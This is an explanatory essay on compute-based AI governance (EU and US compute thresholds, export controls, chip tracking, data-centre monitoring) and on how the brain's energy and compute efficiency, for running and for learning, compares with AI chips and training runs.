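# Would Brain-Like Energy Efficiency Undermine Compute-Based AI Governance?

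## What does compute-based AI governance measure, and why?

Compute-based AI governance regulates artificial intelligence through "compute", a term that covers both the calculation AI systems need and the hardware that performs it. The European Union attaches legal duties to AI models whose training took more than a set amount of calculation. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and several researchers have proposed treaties that would limit how much compute anyone may put into a model. These measures vary widely in strictness, but they are based on the same assumption that capable AI is made by a rich organisation running thousands of scarce chips in a large building for weeks or months, using a great deal of electricity.

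Compute is easier to regulate than other possible targets, such as data, algorithms or finished models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons. Compute is detectable, because training needs physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because governments can restrict access to advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, because a count of operations gives a rough measure of what a system can do. An algorithm, by contrast, may fit on a few pages, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy.

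Unlike large AI systems, the human brain runs on about 20 watts and needs no data centre. Whether that should worry a regulator depends on what the rules measure.

### Operations, energy and chips

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A FLOP count measures total computation, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Similarly, a joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A chip's hardware efficiency, in FLOP per joule, is its FLOP/s divided by its watts.

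*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip for data centres that can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed for a week (604,800 seconds), one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The EU's legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 53,000 A100s running at full speed for a week, or about 1,000 running for a year. Real training runs would need more because they never reach a chip's full speed. The version of the A100 with the highest power draw uses up to 400 watts. At that power, it uses about 240 million joules (67 kilowatt-hours) in a week, and its hardware efficiency is a little under 800 billion FLOP per joule.

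AI developers use compute for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing large amounts of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. One answer takes far less compute than training did, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and its total inference compute can then exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Most rules count only training compute. Large training runs have usually happened in one place over a limited time, whereas copies of a finished model can run on many separate machines.

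Both jobs mostly run on AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common kind is the GPU, which chipmakers first developed for computer graphics. The choice of chip can greatly change how much hardware a task needs. Hooker (2024) gives an example in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores, the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers, to train a system to recognise cats. A year later, another paper described how to do the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

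### The tools, and what has to be true for them to work

A **training-compute threshold** is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty or prohibition applies to a model or its developer. It measures the total computation used to train one model. It works only if dangerous abilities appear mainly in models above the threshold and developers count their FLOP honestly. Ansari points out that the EU rules and the former US reporting rules both rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

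**Chip export controls** restrict exports based on a chip's performance and destination. The United States limited exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, using performance thresholds to define the restricted items. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. They are based on the assumption that capable AI requires large numbers of the best chips, and that buyers without them cannot substitute a larger number of weaker chips or rent time on advanced chips owned by someone else. They also depend on officials being able to tell where chips end up after a sale, but Ansari finds that nothing in the controls themselves provides for that.

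**Chip tracking** would fill part of this gap. A registry would record who holds which chip and where. A more ambitious version, on-chip metering, would have the chip count its own operations and perhaps stop at a limit set by a licence. Nvidia's H100, the A100's successor, already contains debugging counters that engineers could adapt, though a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop proper metering, then another four years to get it into enough chips. Tracking and metering make sense only if capable AI runs on a class of hardware small and distinctive enough to track.

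**Monitoring of data centres** tracks how chips are used, through cloud companies' billing records, identity checks on large customers, electricity meters and infrared images of buildings. The signal can be strong. Training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or the power of 7,500 human brains. But climate simulations and financial modelling also use a lot of power, and Ansari knows of no published figures on how often power monitoring would fail to tell these workloads apart from AI training. The method works only if AI training is large and concentrated enough to stand out.

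**International limits on training** exist only as proposals. Ansari describes one by Belfield that includes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another, which Ramiah and colleagues call a "Global Compute Pause Button", would combine chip registries and licensing with FLOP caps enforced by the hardware itself. These proposals would require measuring the compute that states and companies hold or use. They also rest on the strongest assumption of any compute-based rule, because they are meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. A reporting rule that misses one developer in ten still shows a regulator most of what is being developed, but a treaty with this aim works only if there is no way to build such a system below the cap, or at least none that a cheater could find. The mechanisms it would depend on, such as on-chip metering, are also the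 furthest from ready.

### The thresholds in law

Training-compute thresholds are the most developed of these tools and the only one with a settled legal wording. This is how they stood in December 2026:

| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP: presumed to have "high impact capabilities" | None | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
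| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data) | None | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |

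Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high impact capabilities, however much compute went into it. A model that passes 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model far below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

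Under paragraph 3 of the article, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary, for example because of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Efficiency gains would be a reason to lower the threshold, but the pressure so far has been to raise it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold was still 10^25 in July.

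The three American states share one definition. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about a new model and reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days.

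New York's first version of the RAISE Act defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute overall, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature then replaced that test with California's revenue test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois definitions "materially identical" to those in California and New York. The main new requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a yearly independent audit of large developers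 from 2028. The Illinois and New York laws take effect on the same date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Revenue is a measure of the company, not the model. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost around $70 million on rented chips, counting only the final training run. A well-funded start-up with few customers could pay that and still avoid the heavier duties. If a more efficient method produced an equally capable model with 10^24 operations, the start-up would avoid the state laws entirely. California's legislators seem to have had something like this in mind, since SB 53's opening findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions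 every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must favour tests that a developer can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify.

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers training models above that threshold to notify the federal government and share their safety test results. Separately, the order required owners of computing clusters with fast networking between chips and a speed above 10^20 operations per second to report them, whatever they used them for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the United States has had no federal training-compute threshold since.

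### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the fullest case for thresholds. In their account, training compute correlates with a model's loss (its rate of error on data), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. Each of these links is imperfect, so compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk. The evidence is best for the link between compute and loss. Researchers have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute increases, with data and parameters to match, and they call these regular mathematical relationships scaling laws. Capabilities improve less smoothly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article, the models that led up to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply.

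Compute is a convenient measure for regulators. Developers can estimate it before training starts from the model's design and the amount of data, and they have to do so anyway to budget. That gives regulators time to require safeguards such as strong security while the model is still in training. Outsiders can also check it. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the customer's code or data. A company can hold down a model's score on a particular test more easily than it can hold down compute, because with a given training method, less compute produces a weaker model.

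Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that a threshold should be an "initial filter" that picks out the few models worth a closer look. Evaluations of what those models can do then determine which precautions to require. Other fields use thresholds in the same way. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act applies extra scrutiny to online platforms with 45 million monthly users, although platforms don't suddenly become dangerous at that size.

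Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks compute thresholds are a bad filter. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so any fixed threshold will soon be outdated. Much of the evidence comes from small models outperforming large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, clearly beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Better data and training methods explain much of this, and a FLOP count measures neither. A training FLOP count also excludes the extra compute a model can use at inference to work longer on a problem, which can change its risk profile after training. Hooker adds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number, and that the rules define the count so loosely that companies can exploit it.

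The examples prove somewhat less than they appear to. Parameter count doesn't measure training compute, since a small model trained on an enormous amount of text can use more FLOP than a big one trained on little. The winning models were also newer than the ones they beat. The comparisons show that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls over time, which Heim and Koessler accept. Hooker's complaint that the thresholds are arbitrary is harder to answer, and Heim and Koessler themselves admit to great uncertainty about where to set them.

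Human rights advocates also object that systems using little compute can cause serious harm. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes a simple risk-profiling algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It needed very little computing power, yet it discriminated systematically against minorities and low-income families and led to unjust debts, separated families and suicides. This is a conclusive argument against regulating AI *only* by compute, but hardly anyone wants to do that. Heim and Koessler would handle such harms through rules on how organisations use AI, and say that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

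Defenders mainly reply to Hooker that the most advanced models have used the most compute, even while small models improved. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this point when GPT-4 was the leading model, arguing that if new dangers come from new abilities, they will probably appear first in the models developers spend the most on. Van der Geest counters with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that matched much larger American models with significantly less compute. Still, the number of models above the 10^26 threshold is growing. In 2024, Hooker wrote that no deployed model met it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful in 2026 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

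Much of this dispute depends on which models a threshold is meant to identify. Compute identifies the most advanced models of the day reasonably well, provided someone keeps updating the threshold. It is less suited to finding every model that could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. That danger starts at a fixed level of ability, and the compute needed to reach that level keeps shrinking, so a threshold can miss more of these models over time. This is also why Heim and Koessler see reasons both to lower the threshold, because efficient methods make smaller training runs more capable, and to raise it, because cheaper compute brings more small developers above it and some models above it may turn out to be harmless.

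They expect any weakening of the link to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust. They also say compute would become a less useful measure if a way of building AI emerged that didn't use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which the scaling laws rest.

### The 20-watt puzzle

The human brain is a working example of general intelligence built in another way. It can design experiments, prove theorems and invent weapons on 20 watts, while a single A100 at full load draws as much power as twenty brains. This raises the question of whether dangerous AI needs a visible footprint, meaning chips, buildings, electricity and money on a scale that an outsider could notice.

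One answer is that the brain's efficiency is physically possible, but no engineer knows how to build a machine that matches it. Birds flew long before people did, and the first aeroplanes were far less efficient than birds. This is reassuring only while engineers lack that knowledge, and nobody can say how long that will be. Another answer is that 20 watts is the power needed to run a brain that has already learned, whereas the legal thresholds count the compute used in training. Brain and machine can therefore differ in the resources needed to perform a task (the running gap) and in the resources needed to acquire the ability (the learning gap). A machine might match the brain on one and not the other, and a rule that counts training FLOP would miss a very different set of systems than a meter on a building's power supply would.

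## How much less energy does a brain use to think than a computer?

The figure of 20 watts for the brain's power use comes from measurements of its metabolism. A single H100 GPU can draw 700 watts, 35 times as much. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) write that the world's largest supercomputer draws more than a million times as much power as the brain. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than large AI models use.

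These comparisons leave out how much work each side does. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) criticizes comparisons in watts for this reason in *More than MACs*, since an H100 can write answers for dozens of people at once while a brain holds one conversation. The gap in running energy therefore has to be measured in joules per unit of work, but the unit is hard to choose. Researchers have counted arithmetic operations, signals crossing synapses, and words. Depending on the unit, the brain is anywhere from thousands of times more efficient than a chip to dozens of times less efficient.

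### Counting arithmetic

An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers (numbers stored in 16 binary digits). At 700 watts, that is about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The brain's efficiency is harder to calculate. The brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so researchers have to estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same job.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a detailed report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tries to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can perform, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts.

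Carlsmith most trusts the method of counting the brain's signals. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses, the junctions where it can make other neurons more or less likely to fire. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the work, uses a rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second for each neuron, which is lower than the rate in many earlier estimates. At that rate, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second.

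Carlsmith then allows 1 to 100 FLOP per crossing. One FLOP covers the simplest account, in which a spike adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's input, and the other two orders of magnitude leave room for complications. Multiplying the low ends gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high ends 10^17. Carlsmith separately allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which gives the same range for the whole brain. Learning is more uncertain, but Carlsmith thinks it plausibly fits too, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. The brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, probably add little because they are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

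Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

Estimates of the brain's computation based on the parts that computers can already imitate vary widely. One image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so 10^10 FLOP/s is enough for some of the work of the visual cortex, which has perhaps 1–10% of the brain's neurons. Scaling up by neuron count alone would give the whole brain only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, but the visual cortex does much more than label pictures. Estimates based on networks that predict the firing of cells in the retina are much higher, at 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives both methods less weight than the count of signals.

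Chips have also changed since the H100. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts Nvidia's R200, which went into volume production in 2026, at 1.8 to 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule. This table divides Carlsmith's estimates by 20 watts and compares them with both chips:

| Brain's compute | FLOP per joule at 20 W | Brain against H100 (peak, 16-bit) | Brain against R200 (peak, 4-bit) |
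|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 | About 3 times worse | 36–50 times worse |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | About 35 times better | 2–3 times better |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | About 3,500 times better | 200–280 times better |

The R200 column overstates the chip's efficiency. It uses Nvidia's advertised peak, which counts multiplications the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero, and real workloads run well below any peak. Sharma uses 10^12 operations per joule for real work, which makes the brain 50 times more energy-efficient in the middle case. The 4-bit arithmetic is more reasonable than it looks, though. Neuroscientists have estimated that a synapse stores about 4.7 bits, so 16-bit numbers may be more precise than anything the brain uses.

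If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for a human-level system, its arithmetic would fit on about one H100 running at full speed and drawing 700 watts. At 10^13 FLOP/s, it would take 7 watts. At 10^17, it would take about 100 H100s and 70 kilowatts, less than half of what the training of BLOOM drew. An inspector monitoring electricity use would be very unlikely to detect either of the two smaller systems. A single system would need its own power station only at 10^21 FLOP/s, in the unlikely tail of Carlsmith's estimates, where it would draw about 700 megawatts.

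Carlsmith attaches two conditions to all of this. Someone has to create the software, which may be very hard, and the computer needs enough memory and fast enough access to it, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

### Counting synaptic events

Olin-Ammentorp compares one spike crossing one synapse with one operation on a chip, which avoids guessing how many FLOP a spike equals. The average neuron fires 0.7 times a second, so the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses carry 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 of these events a second. Dividing by the brain's 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion events per joule, or 3.5 to 35 TOPS/W (trillions of operations per second per watt) in chipmakers' units.

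Olin-Ammentorp compared this range with a survey of 170 AI accelerators (AI chips and systems built from them). Most fall below even 3.5. Some accelerators that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed that figure, and if the trend continues, the rest of the gap could close within a decade.

Olin-Ammentorp's estimate uses nearly the same calculation as Carlsmith's, with the number of operations per spike fixed at one, so their agreement adds little confidence. Olin-Ammentorp also concedes that treating a synapse as a single multiplication is "undoubtedly reductive".

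The brain also saves energy because its neurons rarely fire, which the count doesn't show. A typical neuron receives about 4,200 inputs a second through some 6,000 synapses and fires only once every 1.4 seconds. A synapse adds to the total only when a spike reaches it. A chip saves some work when its inputs are zero, but it mostly multiplies everything. A computer that updated each of 10^14 artificial synapses 100 times a second would perform 10^16 operations a second, about 140 times the number of spikes that cross the same number of synapses in a brain. A chip could therefore match the brain's energy per operation and still use far more energy overall, because it needs so many more operations.

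### Counting words

Another approach is to measure output rather than internal activity. People speak about 200 words a minute, mostly between 100 and 300. A brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, so Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a human speaker uses 6 joules per word.

Language models produce tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Olin-Ammentorp counts two tokens per word. The energy data for 12 models came from *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), a public set of measurements on Nvidia chips. The models used clearly less energy per word than the speaker. Newer measurements in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), by Chung, Wu and colleagues, are consistent with this. They ran Qwen 3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on an Nvidia B200 chip. In ordinary chat it used 0.151 joules per token, or about 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the speaker's 6 joules.

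That chip was handling up to 512 requests at once, and most of the advantage comes from there. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and multiply them by the user's data. Fetching them for one user costs nearly as much as fetching them for 64, because the same parameters serve every request. Companies therefore process many requests together, which engineers call batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token, E, for a batch of b requests as:

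E(b) ≈ (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

Here k is the fixed energy of each step, used mainly to move the parameters, and m is the extra energy for each request. As b grows, k/b approaches zero.

The formula fits real measurements well. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the same Qwen model on one H100 and measured 12.85 joules per token for a single request, 0.88 for 16 requests and 0.30 for 64. Fitting the formula to the first and last figures gives a k of about 12.7 joules and an m of about 0.1. It then predicts 0.90 joules for 16 requests, compared with the measured 0.88. On these numbers, about 99% of the energy a model uses when serving one person is the fixed part, k.

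Assuming two tokens per word, the model uses 26 joules per word when serving a single user, about four times as much as a human speaker's brain. With four or five users, it uses about the same energy per word as the speaker's brain, and with 64 it uses 0.6 joules, a tenth as much. When serving 64 users, the chip draws 446 watts and produces about 1,500 tokens a second. That is as many words as 220 people talking at once, whose brains would together use about 4,500 watts.

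Larger models on larger machines show the same reversal. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) sent one request at a time to a server with eight H100s. The models used 9.8 to 33 joules per token, or 20 to 66 joules per word, which is roughly 3 to 11 times the speaker's figure. Batching cut the energy 6.6-fold on average, much less than the 43-fold saving in Verma's test. The tasks probably explain a good part of the difference. Verma used short school maths problems, whereas Yang and Armour used competition maths and programming, which need longer answers. Longer answers take up more memory, so fewer requests can share a batch.

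Batching saves energy for a company with millions of users, but not for a household robot with its own copy of a model. One user can also benefit by running 64 copies of a model as a team of agents, because the parameters are fetched once for all of them. On Verma's figures, that team fits on a single H100 drawing less than 500 watts. The model would be mid-sized and far from the most capable available, but nobody could detect the team from its electricity use.

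### Is the speaker's 6 joules fair?

Olin-Ammentorp attributes all 20 watts to speech, although a speaker's brain is also seeing, hearing and regulating the body. The argument is that a brain can't switch these jobs off, so their energy should count. That makes sense for deciding whether to give a task to a person or a machine, but it is a poor way to judge the efficiency of the brain's language circuits, which is what an engineer hoping to copy them would want to know. If speech took a tenth of the brain's power (a share picked only for illustration), a word would take 0.6 joules, the same as Verma's model with 64 users.

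The computer's energy figure is also incomplete, because these measurements cover only the chips. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that serving its models takes about 1.7 times the energy of the active chips, once cooling, idle machines and other overheads are included. That would raise 0.3 joules per word to about 0.5. If we count the cooling, we should arguably also count the body that keeps the brain alive. The whole body uses about 100 watts, which works out to 30 joules per spoken word.

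A word is also an uneven unit. ML.ENERGY warns that energy per token doesn't reflect how wordy a model is, and many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In tests by Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B used an average of 95 joules for a chat reply, an amount a brain uses in about five seconds. With reasoning switched on, it used an average of 2,192 joules to answer a harder problem, an amount a brain uses in just under two minutes. The averages across all the models they tested were 184 and 4,625 joules. Yang and Armour switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found that it raised energy use 3.7-fold on average. Eight of the 44 pairs they compared scored worse with reasoning on.

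Measuring energy per correct answer accounts for the wordiness. Yang and Armour included problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Among the 29 set-ups that solved at least 80% of the problems, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours of chip energy. Human contestants have three hours for 15 problems. The brain of one who solved them all would use 60 watt-hours, or 4 per correct answer, and most contestants solve far fewer. The most efficient machines therefore use about as little energy per correct answer as people do on this task. The machine figures are again for batched problems, though, and a machine working on one problem at a time would use several times more.

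### Memory, and the cost of moving data

The need for batching points to the brain's much larger storage capacity. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, based on 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at 4.7 bits each. The largest of the 170 accelerators in the survey holds 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less.

The brain also doesn't have to move the contents of this memory to use them, because a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it to the signals passing through. On a chip, the fastest kind of memory sits beside the arithmetic circuits, but it needs six transistors per bit and takes up a lot of room. An H100 has only 50 megabytes of it in its main shared cache. The model's parameters are stored in 80 gigabytes of denser, slower memory next to the processor, which can transfer up to 3.3 terabytes a second. At that speed, reading all 80 gigabytes once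 takes 24 milliseconds. A model that fills that memory and uses every parameter for every token therefore can't write more than about 40 tokens a second for a single user, however fast the arithmetic is.

Moving the data also takes energy, because sending each bit along a wire means charging or discharging the wire, and longer wires take more. Yang and Armour demonstrated the effect of distance by running two models that were too big for the fast memory of Nvidia's GH200 chip, which left 57% of one and 91% of the other in the memory of the neighbouring general-purpose processor. Compared with the trend for models that fit, these two ran at 4–22% of the speed and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token.

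Brains use energy to communicate too, and Sharma cites an estimate that communication accounts for about 95% of the energy neurons use. But neurons communicate in spikes, which the average neuron sends less than once a second, while a chip moves billions of parameters for every token. Some designers have tried to imitate the brain's arrangement by spreading a model over many small processors, each with its own memory. These designs mostly use a fast kind of memory that takes up a lot of space, so they soon run out of it. Even the Cerebras CS-3, which uses an entire silicon wafer as one chip, may need extra memory off the wafer.

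How much this matters depends on whether human-level ability needs that much storage. If it does, Carlsmith's FLOP figures greatly understate the hardware needed to run such a system. Just holding 59 terabytes would take about 200 of the largest accelerators in the survey, and 590 terabytes would take about 2,000. But a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each occupies half a terabyte, less than a hundredth of the low estimate for the brain, and models of about that size already match people at many tasks. The size of the brain's storage alone doesn't show whether the brain uses most of it for things a language model can do without, such as controlling a body or remembering a life, or whether the models still lack abilities that depend on it.

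### Do neurons compute in FLOP at all?

Many neuroscientists would object to the units in most of these comparisons. An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. A real neuron has branches, synapses and ion channels (pores that let charged particles through its membrane), any of which may process information too. Chiel and colleagues argue that the brain's efficiency in FLOP may stay unknown until someone defines a biological equivalent, which they call the "BioFlop". They also cite a calculation, based on figures from the Blue Brain Project (a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain), that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year.

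Carlsmith has a reasonable reply to the complaint about units. One can work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job as a steel one, even though it makes no sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. In the same way, 10^15 FLOP/s can be enough to match the brain's performance even if nothing in the brain resembles a FLOP. That figure would not be the brain's own speed or the minimum that any machine would need.

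The Blue Brain figure is for simulating the brain's machinery, not for doing the tasks the brain does. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes a much more powerful computer than the calculator, but doing the same sums does not. Carlsmith lists this among the reasons why counting mechanisms may overestimate the computation a task needs. The biological detail could still matter. One group trained a deep neural network to mimic a single neuron, and the size of that network could suggest about 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. The brain would then be tens of millions of times more energy-efficient than an H100.

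The ratios in the table are therefore only a range, with an uncertain upper end. The claim that the brain is a thousand times more efficient than a chip is one point in that range. The synaptic comparison is less certain, since it depends directly on one spike being worth one multiplication. The memory estimate is similarly uncertain, but it is probably too low. The 4.7 bits reflect only differences in the size and shape of synapses, so if their chemistry also stores information, the upper estimate of the brain's capacity should be more than 590 terabytes.

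The figures for words and exam answers require only a measurement of energy and a count of finished work, so they don't depend on any theory of the neuron. They show that machines use no more energy than the brain on some language and maths tasks when many requests share a chip, but usually use more when one user has the chip to themselves. The figures cover only work that people can do through a keyboard. Chiel and colleagues point out that driving to work, which most adults find easy, turned out to be much harder for machines than enthusiasts expected. No one has comparable energy figures for everything else a brain does with its 20 watts.

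## How much less energy and compute does a brain use to learn?

Unlike an AI model, a brain learns and works at the same time, on the same 20 watts, so there is no separate figure for the energy it uses to learn. The upper limit is all the energy the brain uses between birth and capable adulthood. Thirty years is a generous estimate of that period, and is about 950 million seconds.

A brain running at 20 watts for thirty years uses 1.9 × 10^10 joules, or 5.3 megawatt-hours (MWh). Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP over the same period, or about 10^24. That is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the 10^26 operations in the American state laws. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore reach adult ability without coming under the state laws, and in the EU the Commission would have to designate it individually. The training would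 take 1,000 H100s about eleven days at full speed and would cost about $700,000 at the price behind Heim and Koessler's cost estimate.

The energy figure is fairly firm, but the compute figure is as uncertain as the brain's speed:

| Brain's compute | Thirty years of it | Against the EU's 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | About 10^22 FLOP | A thousandth | A ten-thousandth |
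| 10^15 FLOP/s | About 10^24 FLOP | A tenth | A hundredth |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | About 10^26 FLOP | Ten times over | Just under |

Counting twenty years instead of thirty would lower each figure by a third, which hardly matters in a range this wide.

### Compared with the training runs of 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. That is about 500 times the compute a human brain uses in thirty years, by the middle estimate for the brain, and about 58,000 times the energy.

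The energy ratio is larger than the compute ratio because the brain does more computation per joule. Grok 4's training performed about 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, counting all the energy the data centre used, while a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 5 × 10^13, about 110 times as many. Grok 4's training therefore used roughly 500 times as much compute as a brain uses to learn, and roughly 500 × 110, or 55,000, times as much energy. Better chips can reduce only the factor of 110. They would not change how much compute training takes, which is what a training-compute threshold measures.

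OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is larger still. It took nearly 10^27 calculations to train, or about 1,000 lives of brain computation, according to New York Times figures reported in *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026). GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10^19 calculations in 2018, which a brain would perform in five hours at the middle estimate. The larger models also know far more than any one person, so some of the extra compute goes toward that breadth, though nobody has measured how much.

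Olin-Ammentorp finds that 25 years of human life use about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the size of the trillion-parameter models. The human total of 22 MWh counts the whole body at about 100 watts, on the grounds that all of it may help to gather information. The brain alone would use 4.4 MWh, so people would look five times more efficient on the brain-only basis that Olin-Ammentorp uses for speech.

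Brains may need less energy and compute to learn partly because they store what they learn more selectively. Standard training uses backpropagation to work out how changing each parameter would affect the model's error, then adjusts all the parameters, and repeats this for each batch of data. The brain mostly changes only in the regions involved in an experience. Olin-Ammentorp knows of no method that updates a large language model so selectively and still works well.

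### Words heard and words read

People also learn language from much less data than large language models do. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, and 10 trillion would be 200,000 times as many as the five-year-old has heard.

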